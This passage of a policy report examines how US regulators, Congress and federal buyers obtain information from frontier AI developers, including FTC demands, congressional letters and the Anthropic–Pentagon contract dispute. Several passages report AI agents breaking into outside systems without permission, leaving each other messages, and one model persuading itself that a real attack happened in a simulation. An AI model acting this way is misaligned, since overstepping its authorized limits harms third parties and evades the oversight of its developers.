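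The internal-use summaries fall somewhere between these cases. Like the children's assessments, they contain judgments about risk, but the company is summarizing work it has already done and does not have to decide which speech is harmful. A state that responded to the gaps in SB 53 by demanding raw test results and incident logs might be in a stronger legal position than one that demanded longer opinions about risk, because the results and logs are facts the company has already recorded.

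## FTC investigative demands and congressional inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand the raw test results and incident logs that SB 53 lets companies keep private. It enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and in that role it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents on 14 October 2026. Members of Congress had been writing to the companies since early August, usually without the power to compel a reply.

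### How a civil investigative demand works

A civil investigative demand (CID) is a form of subpoena that the FTC can send before it files a lawsuit. According to an FTC overview (2025), a CID can require existing documents and testimony, but also written reports and answers to questions, which an ordinary FTC subpoena cannot. The FTC could therefore ask a developer how often its AI agents had reached the internet without permission, even if the company had never recorded the number.

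Before FTC staff can send a civil investigative demand, the commissioners must adopt a resolution authorizing compulsory demands on the subject, and one commissioner must sign the demand. In November 2023, the commissioners adopted a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI or claim to. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* describes it as a way to speed up such investigations.

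The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires a civil investigative demand (CID) to identify the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, and to allow a reasonable time to collect documents. The company must answer every question under oath or give its reasons for objecting. Someone responsible for the answers must also certify under oath that the company has submitted everything the demand required. An employee who knowingly signs a false certificate risks prosecution, whereas leaving an embarrassing incident out of a voluntary disclosure, such as a company blog post, usually breaks no rule.

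The company's lawyers then negotiate with FTC staff. The agency's rules require a meeting, normally within 14 days, and staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadlines. A company that still objects can petition the commission to change or withdraw the demand. It has 20 days to do so, or until the answers are due if that is sooner, unless staff allow longer. Meanwhile it must comply with any part it has not challenged.

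The petition goes to the same commissioners who authorized the demand, so it often fails. It also normally becomes public, which gives a company that values privacy a reason to settle with the staff instead. These talks can take months. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, petitioned in January 2026, almost eight months after it received its demand. By then it had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten work sessions, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

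If a company ignores a CID, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order it to comply. There is no automatic fine for ignoring the CID, but the court can punish anyone who disobeys its order for contempt. The law firm BCLP points out that these lawsuits are public and that the FTC has limited resources to bring them, which gives both sides reasons to avoid court.

### The Morton Salt test

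A company that does make the FTC go to court will usually lose, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports to find out whether they had obeyed. The producers refused. The Court sided with the FTC and set out three conditions for a valid demand:

- the agency has the authority to conduct the inquiry;
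- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The agency does not need evidence that anyone has broken the law. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion alone, and said that it could seek the reports even out of "nothing more than official curiosity." But the Court warned that an inquiry could exceed the agency's power if it were too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject.

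Later courts added that a demand may not be unduly burdensome, which generally means that complying must not seriously disrupt the business. A frontier developer with thousands of staff would have trouble proving such disruption. Relevance is a more promising objection, but courts judge it by the purpose stated in the commission's resolution, and the 2023 resolution on AI is very broad.

### Section 6(b) orders and what they have produced

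Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to report on their business and practices without suspecting anyone of an offence. The FTC mainly uses these orders for studies, although it relied on the same section to question the salt producers. It can publish parts of what it learns if this serves the public interest. A company that ignores an order starts to owe a daily penalty if it still has not complied 30 days after a formal notice of default.

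In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wanted to know how investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies affected competition, and gave the companies 45 days to respond, according to ExecutiveGov.

In a report published a year later, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and certain rights to be consulted, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that these deals could make it expensive for developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that their rivals could not get. The study revealed much more about who had power over frontier developers than about what their models could do, which it barely covered.

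The second set of orders, issued in September 2025, dealt more directly with safety. The FTC sent them to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It asked how the companies tested for and reduced harm, particularly to children, what they told users and parents about the risks, and how they used personal information from conversations. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. The answers remain confidential except for anything the FTC chooses to publish. Even complete answers would cover only the companion products, not the companies' work on hacking or biology.

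### The demands of October 2026

The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to television news reports relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC sent its civil investigative demands two weeks later.

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). They request documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify about their products. Curi attributes these details to one unnamed source. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas and their consumer-protection purpose but would not comment further, according to *FTC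 issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

The requested marketing materials are relevant to an investigation of rogue agents because, to prove deception, the FTC has to show what a company told its customers as well as what actually happened. An earlier CID to OpenAI, in 2023, also focused on advertising and on what the company had said about its products' limits and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Two years later, the FTC had brought no public case from it.

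Curi's source expected the FTC to send demands to outside AI organizations later. Bot Mutiny names METR, the nonprofit that examined incidents at both companies, as one that the FTC planned to ask. Questioning METR could be more useful than questioning the developers again, because METR has seen some of the records and the FTC could compare its account with the developers' sworn answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had until about 3 November to petition against the demands, unless the FTC's staff gave them longer or set an earlier date for answers. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not see what the companies handed over unless the agency sues or settles.

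A settlement could give the FTC information for much longer than the investigation itself. When Google and Facebook settled privacy cases with the FTC in 2011, they agreed to outside assessments of their privacy programs every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement on AI safety would put one developer under something close to a standing duty to report to the FTC, without any new law from Congress.

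### What consumer protection leaves out

The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It calls a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Both definitions depend on an effect on consumers, and consumers do not buy a model that only the developer's staff use.

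The FTC would therefore find it hard to justify asking whether such a model could help someone design a pathogen, or when the company plans to train its successor and on what hardware. BIS could have asked all of this under its proposed quarterly reporting rule. A CID can require a company to state in writing what it knows, but the statute does not require the company to run new experiments or let FTC staff test the model. The European Commission can test models itself.

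The gap is smaller for incidents. If a developer tells customers that it runs dangerous tests in isolation, the FTC can ask for records that show whether this was true, even if the tested model was a prototype. An agent that breaks into a software-hosting company may also harm that company's users, who had no way to avoid it. The statute requires only that the information be relevant to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, and information about an unreleased model may well be.

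The FTC has more to investigate when a company makes detailed promises about safety than when it says almost nothing. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, which the FTC could compare with internal records. But the agency would still have to show that a false statement in the framework mattered to consumers, and few consumers have read these frameworks.

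State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and a coalition of them requested information from OpenAI in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

### Delay and confidentiality

The FTC sent its demands 85 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and the answers were due even later. By then OpenAI had published a technical report and Anthropic had published several. A civil investigative demand is a poor way to learn of a danger in time to prevent it, but the FTC can still use one to find out what those reports left out.

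Confidentiality helps the FTC get sensitive documents, but it also limits who else can use them. The agency can share material with other law enforcement bodies that agree to protect it. CAISI has government experts who test models, but it enforces no law, so it might not qualify. An FTC lawyer could have an incident log that a CAISI engineer would understand better but might not be allowed to see. The confidentiality rules do not, however, prevent the FTC from giving material to a congressional committee.

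### Political use and the Media Matters case

The FTC needs so little evidence to issue a civil investigative demand (CID) that the power is open to abuse, and a recent dispute has tested how far courts will restrain it. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported that advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, sued. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page CID in an investigation into whether critics of online content had organized illegal advertising boycotts.

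The demand covered 20 categories of information, including the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications with other organizations. The FTC did not specify in it what violation it was investigating, though the statute requires this. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) recounts that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had called for investigations of advertiser boycotts shortly before his appointment, and that he hired senior staff who had publicly insulted the group.

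Media Matters sued the FTC in June 2025, and in August a district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for protected speech. In October the appeals court voted two to one to leave that order in place during the FTC's appeal. The recipient of a CID normally has to wait for the FTC to seek enforcement in court before challenging it, but the majority made an exception because the demand was already harming Media Matters' reporting, for instance by discouraging other groups from working with the organization. The majority also stressed that its decision was preliminary and that the facts were unusual.

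The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, along with its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British group, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The FTC said a settlement with advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The Media Matters case ended on 4 May. According to Media Matters (2026), which called the outcome a "complete and total victory", the FTC promised never to send it a substantially similar demand and confirmed in writing that the group was not a target.

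Because the parties settled, the appeals court never issued a final ruling. Media Matters argued that a Supreme Court decision that spring, in favor of an anti-abortion pregnancy center, also supported its right to sue early (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). NewsGuard is still fighting the FTC. In October 2026, the D.C. Circuit questioned the company's lawyer about the harm it had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

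OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to use this precedent. Their models broke into other organizations' systems, which gives the FTC an obvious reason to investigate that is unrelated to the companies' opinions. METR might have a better argument because it publishes research, and a broad demand for its unpublished notes could make staff at AI companies less willing to talk to it. It would still need evidence that the FTC was retaliating against it, or at least that the demand was already damaging its work.

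Even a lawful investigation may have political aims. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and he can use the FTC's legal demands to obtain much of what that group could only request in its October instruction. This may be a proper use of the agency, but it leaves companies less able to tell whether a question comes from a consumer-protection lawyer or from the White House.

A change in politics can also end an investigation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of the FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. A later administration could likewise review investigations begun under the current one.

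### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Congress can ask about much more than the FTC can, because it may seek information on any subject on which it could legislate. A committee considering a law on frontier AI could demand an unreleased model's test results without showing that they relate to consumers. The committee can also publish what it receives.

Congress's power to compel answers belongs to the House, the Senate and their committees, which the majority party controls. Depending on its rules, a committee issues a subpoena by a vote or on its chair's authority. If a company defies the subpoena, the full chamber can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, and in some cases Congress can ask a court to order compliance. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that members of the minority cannot issue a subpoena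 or call a hearing on their own.

On 3 August, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, sent the first letter about the Hugging Face break-in, asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The letter was not a subpoena, but companies have more reason to answer a chair than to answer other members, because a chair may be able to obtain one.

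A week later, House Democrats led by Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In the first, 19 members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. In the letter to OpenAI, the Democrats complained that the company had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In the letter to Anthropic, they asked whether the company used the same models internally for other purposes, and why its testing partner, Irregular, had not noticed the intrusions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar).

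### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on the 24 August deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. Neither company released its logs, and Casar called both responses "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

OpenAI mostly referred Casar to material that was already public, including its own report, a conference presentation and the findings of METR and Redwood Research. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) objected that METR and Redwood had received only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. He listed questions that remained open, such as how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorization and whether the company had told any government agency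 about the incident. OpenAI's reply did not name any agency that it had told.

Anthropic explained more in its reply. It said that Mythos 5 had recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behavior. In a separate letter, Casar (2026) answered that no outsider could check this without the logs. His main complaint was that Anthropic had not addressed how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits, or whether the company had told anyone.

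Casar is a critic of the companies, and some of his requests went well beyond the incidents. For example, he asked them to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no developer could honestly do. But his question about the number of internal incidents was reasonable. He could not punish an incomplete answer, whereas the European Commission could when it later asked much the same question.

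The law on false statements also gives less protection here, because it covers congressional investigations only if they have the authority of a committee or another official body of Congress. A misleading reply to Casar's letters would probably not have been a crime, while the same reply to a subcommittee's inquiry might have been.

Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also wrote to OpenAI that month and asked for internal communications and technical records by 1 October, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI responded that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley has a better chance than Casar of getting a committee to back him because he belongs to the Senate majority. However, no committee appears to have subpoenaed either company by early December. Congress also had not passed any of the pending bills,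 such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would give federal agencies a direct right to information about frontier models.

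## Information as a condition of government contracts

Federal agencies can obtain some information without new legislation when they buy AI, because a company that wants the sale has to accept the buyer's terms. Unlike a regulator, which must show that the law entitles it to an answer, an agency buying AI only has to decide that the answer matters to the purchase, and it can buy elsewhere if the company refuses.

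### How a buyer obtains information

An agency can put questions in its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, and reject bids that don't answer them. The contract can then require the company to update its answers or report later events. For example, a long-used standard clause in Pentagon contracts requires contractors to report cyber incidents affecting defense information within 72 hours of discovering them. Contractors must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the Pentagon access for forensic analysis if it asks. This gives the Pentagon much more evidence than SB 53 guarantees California after an incident. But the clause covers systems connected with defense work, so it probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

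Many federal contracts let government auditors examine some of the contractor's records. These rights exist mainly to catch overcharging, and they are narrower when an agency buys a commercial product, as it usually does with AI. An agency that wanted to read a developer's red-teaming logs would need a contract clause granting that access.

Security authorization can give the government more information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process Anthropic went through to sell to the Pentagon. A defense counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest federal cloud security certifications for unclassified information. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving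 it for operations, using prompts that mimic real tasks and comparing the model's answers with those of humans. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so they give the government its own evidence about the model.

Contractors also have reason to answer truthfully. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment. An agency can exclude a company from future work, though the law normally requires notice and a chance to respond first.

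### What agencies must ask about a language model

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for buying AI. It issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. In July President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's director, Russell Vought, turned that order into purchasing rules on 11 December with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

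Agencies must request certain documents for every language model they buy, and may ask for more depending on how they plan to use it.

| Subject | Requested for every purchase | Requested if the agency needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Acceptable use policy; user guides | Tools for customizing the model or comparing it with others |
| Training | Summary, often in a model card | Steps that affect factual accuracy; training done outside the United States; changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
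| Safeguards | Known risks and how the developer reduces them, often in a model card | System prompts (standing instructions to the model); content filters; red-teaming for bias |
| Test results | Benchmark scores, often in a model card | Results and methods of bias tests; scores for honesty and accuracy |
| Intermediaries | Nothing specific | Changes made by a seller that did not develop the model |
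| After the sale | A way for users to report biased or untruthful answers | Updated disclosures when the vendor adds features |

The vendor gives all this information to the buying agency. A reseller first has to get much of it from the developer, and Vought accepts that this depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

The required items are mostly documents that frontier developers already publish. The optional ones would be new to an agency, but Vought tells officials to keep them directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. An official who followed that advice would learn how a developer tests for political bias but very little about whether its model can break into computers. The question about foreign regulators is the most interesting, because the US government could learn what a developer had changed to comply with the EU AI Act. None of the listed items covers incidents,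 the security of model weights or models that only the company's staff use. The memorandum also discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights themselves.

Agencies should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end a contract if the vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem. The same wording would help the government sue over a false answer. But much of the evidence still comes from the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". The rules also exempt national security systems, where a dangerous model could do some of the worst damage. The rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends them, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke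 AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

### The GSA's proposed contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can order from. On 6 March 2026 it proposed adding an AI clause to one large group of these, the Multiple Award Schedule. Contractors would have had to identify every AI system they used to perform the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). They would also have had to disclose modifications to the models and give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Winvale, a contracting consultancy, says they would have had to give 30 days' notice before changing AI suppliers.

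GSA planned to introduce the clause through a routine contract update instead of the usual rulemaking process (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Existing contractors would have had 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts (Bradley 2026), which is faster than most regulators could impose a disclosure duty on a whole industry.

Contractors objected, and GSA first postponed the clause and then rewrote it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the March draft with the version of 17 June. The June version applies only when a language model processes government data, and it exempts models that are part of common products such as word processors. GSA dropped the broad licence and limited the government to uses that the contract describes. It also added a statement that contractors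 need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

The June version specifies more clearly who is responsible for what. It separates the company that trains a model from those that host it, adapt it and deliver it to users, and requires the main contractor to pass on a specific set of duties to each. This could help with the reseller problem, because a developer would have obligations of its own even if another company made the sale. PilieroMazza, a law firm, considers the revised duties far more detailed and enforceable for the companies still covered. Comments closed in early August, and GSA does not appear to have adopted a final clause by early December.

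### The terms the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The March draft's licence for any lawful use resembled a term that the Pentagon was already demanding from AI companies. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term, which led to the largest dispute so far over an AI contract.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for defense customers were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

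In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

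Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

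### What Title I of the Defense Production Act could compel

The relevant part of the Act is Title I, which lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. A willful refusal carries the same penalties as defying a section 705 survey, but Title I grants power to obtain goods and services, not information. The Pentagon did not mention section 705 in its ultimatum.

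It is unclear whether Title I would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms, since every version of its defense policy had included them. It could also have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude fit for autonomous weapons. The government would probably have replied that it wanted the same model and objected only to the contract terms. Anthropic's second argument therefore looks weak, since removing the bans required no change to Claude. Its position would have been much stronger if the Pentagon had wanted the model retrained.

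The government never invoked Title I, so no court had to decide the question. The threat to invoke it later weakened the government's case, because officials had called the company both essential to national security and a danger to it in the same meeting, and those positions are hard to reconcile.

### The supply-chain designation and the two court rulings

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Formal notice followed on 4 March, the same day that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

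The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One, in a federal district court in California, concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The other, in the D.C. Circuit, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin saw no reason to think that a company that openly insisted on contract terms would secretly sabotage one. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why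 milder measures would not work, and Michael had written the risk assessment, a job the department's rules assign to its intelligence under secretary.

The D.C. Circuit, which had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

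Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. The case was still open in November.

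Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can for now remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. Under Lin's decision, the Pentagon cannot stop defense contractors from using Claude for other work, and the president's government-wide ban was unlawful.

### What the dispute shows about the government's bargaining power

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the Pentagon could use Claude. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic withheld test results, training records or incident reports, so the case is not evidence of whether a developer would give up a large contract to keep such information private. It does show how much pressure a buyer can apply and how much of it the law allows.

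The contract gave the Pentagon modest power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, whereas the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other customers, more than a hundred of which contacted it in alarm. Lin found that § 3252 did not authorize that wider boycott. The threat did not make Anthropic accept the term.

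Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and MeriTalk noted that Lin's ruling left it free to do so. An agency could therefore refuse to buy from a developer that would not share its test results. It would face little legal risk if it applied the requirement evenly and followed normal purchasing procedures, but much more if it tried to ruin the developer's other business.

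A refusal to disclose might give the Pentagon a better reason to exclude a company than Anthropic's refusal did. The department's remaining complaint was that a new model is a "black box" in which a supplier could hide something. That fear would be more reasonable if a developer would not explain how it trained the model. Lin would probably still want evidence of likely sabotage, because she rejected the idea that a vendor becomes an adversary by being stubborn about terms, though the D.C. Circuit's majority might accept less.

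The case also exposed a problem with how the Pentagon used information it already had. Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. This was false, since Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department had vetted the company, installed the model and tested it, so somebody there almost certainly knew this. Yet Michael repeated the claim to the court on 17 March, though he had dropped it within a week. An official could have checked the claim by asking Anthropic or a colleague.

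### Where purchasing power runs out

Through contracts, a government can obtain information only from companies that want to sell to it. These include most of the large American developers, but the contracts may not cover everything they make. Vought's rules do not apply to models that agencies download free under an open-source licence, although he tells agencies to check such models before using them. Chinese developers that want no federal business can ignore an agency's questions, much as they could ignore the European Commission's.

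Agencies also ask mainly about the product they are buying. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, which differed from the commercial model and presumably also from the models Anthropic was testing internally. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so no agency would have asked about it as a customer. A contract could require a developer to report on all its models, but GSA's retreat between March and June suggests that the trend is in the other direction.

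Information that a vendor discloses to one agency tends to stay there. OMB plans a shared repository of sample contract terms, but M-26-04 does not create one for vendor disclosures or require agencies to send anything to CAISI. Ten agencies could buy the same model and each collect a model card without sharing what they learned.

Dependence on a supplier weakens the buyer further. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace a product it had just called an unacceptable threat. In April, while the litigation continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. A government in that position cannot credibly threaten to walk away. A buyer has more power when several companies offer similar products. OpenAI, for example, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But officials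 most need information about a model when it can do something no other model can, which is also when they have the fewest alternatives.

The main advantages of contract conditions are speed and legal simplicity. OMB issued its rules 141 days after the president's order, and agencies had another three months to change their procedures. The government did not need a new law or an emergency declaration. But the GSA clause shows that this speed depends on contractors accepting the terms. GSA still had no final version nine months after its first draft, and by then the European Commission had sent its first compulsory questions and received some replies.

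### How developers have responded

Companies have mostly tried to change the terms instead of refusing to sell. GSA responded to their complaints about its first draft by adding the trade secrets protection, narrowing the licence and giving companies a chance to correct problems before losing a contract. In its August comments, ACT (2026), a trade group for app makers, thanked GSA for the changes.

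Anthropic's lawsuits were the exception, and even Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Much of the industry supported it in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed another. In the California case, trade groups for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Some of those contractors might now hesitate to argue with the Pentagon over a disclosure clause, whatever the courts finally decide.

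Developers also linked safety to their government business in the summer of 2026. On 4 August, the White House discussed its unpublished early-access framework with leading companies. The next day, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that technology giants were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Fenwick's analysis of Executive Order 14409, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), had warned that voluntary terms often become contract requirements. Agencies might, for example, begin to buy only from developers that gave the government early access.

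## Whether compelled information is better than volunteered information

Governments may need legal demands to get information from frontier AI developers. Economists have a well-known argument that companies often have good reasons to disclose everything voluntarily, but frontier AI meets few of its conditions. Legal demands can also fail, because a company can avoid having bad results to hand over by not running the tests. American aviation has dealt with both problems since the 1970s by combining compulsory reports with protected voluntary ones.

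### The argument that silence gives companies away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller that knows the quality of its product when buyers do not. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check its claims or the law punishes fraud.

Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so sellers above 50 would do better by revealing their quality. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers lay between 0 and 50 and would value them at 25, so sellers above 25 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has the lowest quality, so a disclosure law is unnecessary.

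The result changes if disclosure costs something, such as lawyers' time or secrets that competitors learn. Let the cost be 10, and let t be the quality at which a seller gains equally from silence and disclosure. Sellers below t stay silent, so buyers value a silent seller at t/2. A seller at t that discloses ends up with t − 10. Therefore:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Sellers below 20 stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 10. The worst sellers gain the most from silence, because buyers cannot distinguish a seller at 2 from one at 19. If the scale measured safety, the worst sellers would be the companies a government most needed to hear from. If disclosure cost 30, the cutoff would rise to 60. Frontier developers probably face high disclosure costs, because details of how they train a model are valuable to rivals.

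Silence becomes even less informative when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any bad news, a case that the economist Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but only half of all companies have tested their products and buyers don't know which. Companies that have not tested have nothing to disclose, and their average quality is 50. Companies that have tested will stay silent if their quality is below V, the value that buyers place on a silent company. Out of every 100 companies, the silent ones are therefore the 50 that did not test and V/2 that did, and the second group has an average quality of V/2:

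V = (50 × 50 + V/2 × V/2) ÷ (50 + V/2), so V ≈ 41

Companies with results below 41 can withhold them and pass for companies with no results. If disclosure also costs 10, the cutoff rises to about 52, and just over half of the companies that know their quality withhold it.

Dye's case fits the AI incidents of 2026 well. Anthropic did not know in May that its models had broken into other organizations' systems in April, so outsiders could infer nothing from its silence that month. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on the year's incidents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. When a developer reports no incidents, a government cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or the company is hiding something.

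Grossman and Milgrom's argument also depends on an audience that punishes silence. Buyers do this when the undisclosed quality affects them, but an escaped agent mostly harms other people, and few customers choose a chatbot by how well its developer contains its experiments. A government could punish silence instead, for example by refusing to buy from developers that withhold test results, but governments have seldom done so.

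### How companies respond to compulsion

A company that is legally required to answer risks penalties if it stays silent, but it still chooses how to word its answer. Its lawyers have reason to read each question narrowly, since anything extra could help a regulator or someone suing the company. Volunteered accounts can be just as guarded, as Australia found when OpenAI reported its agent's break-in as a "security vulnerability". But a demand backed by penalties gives lawyers a stronger reason to review every sentence.

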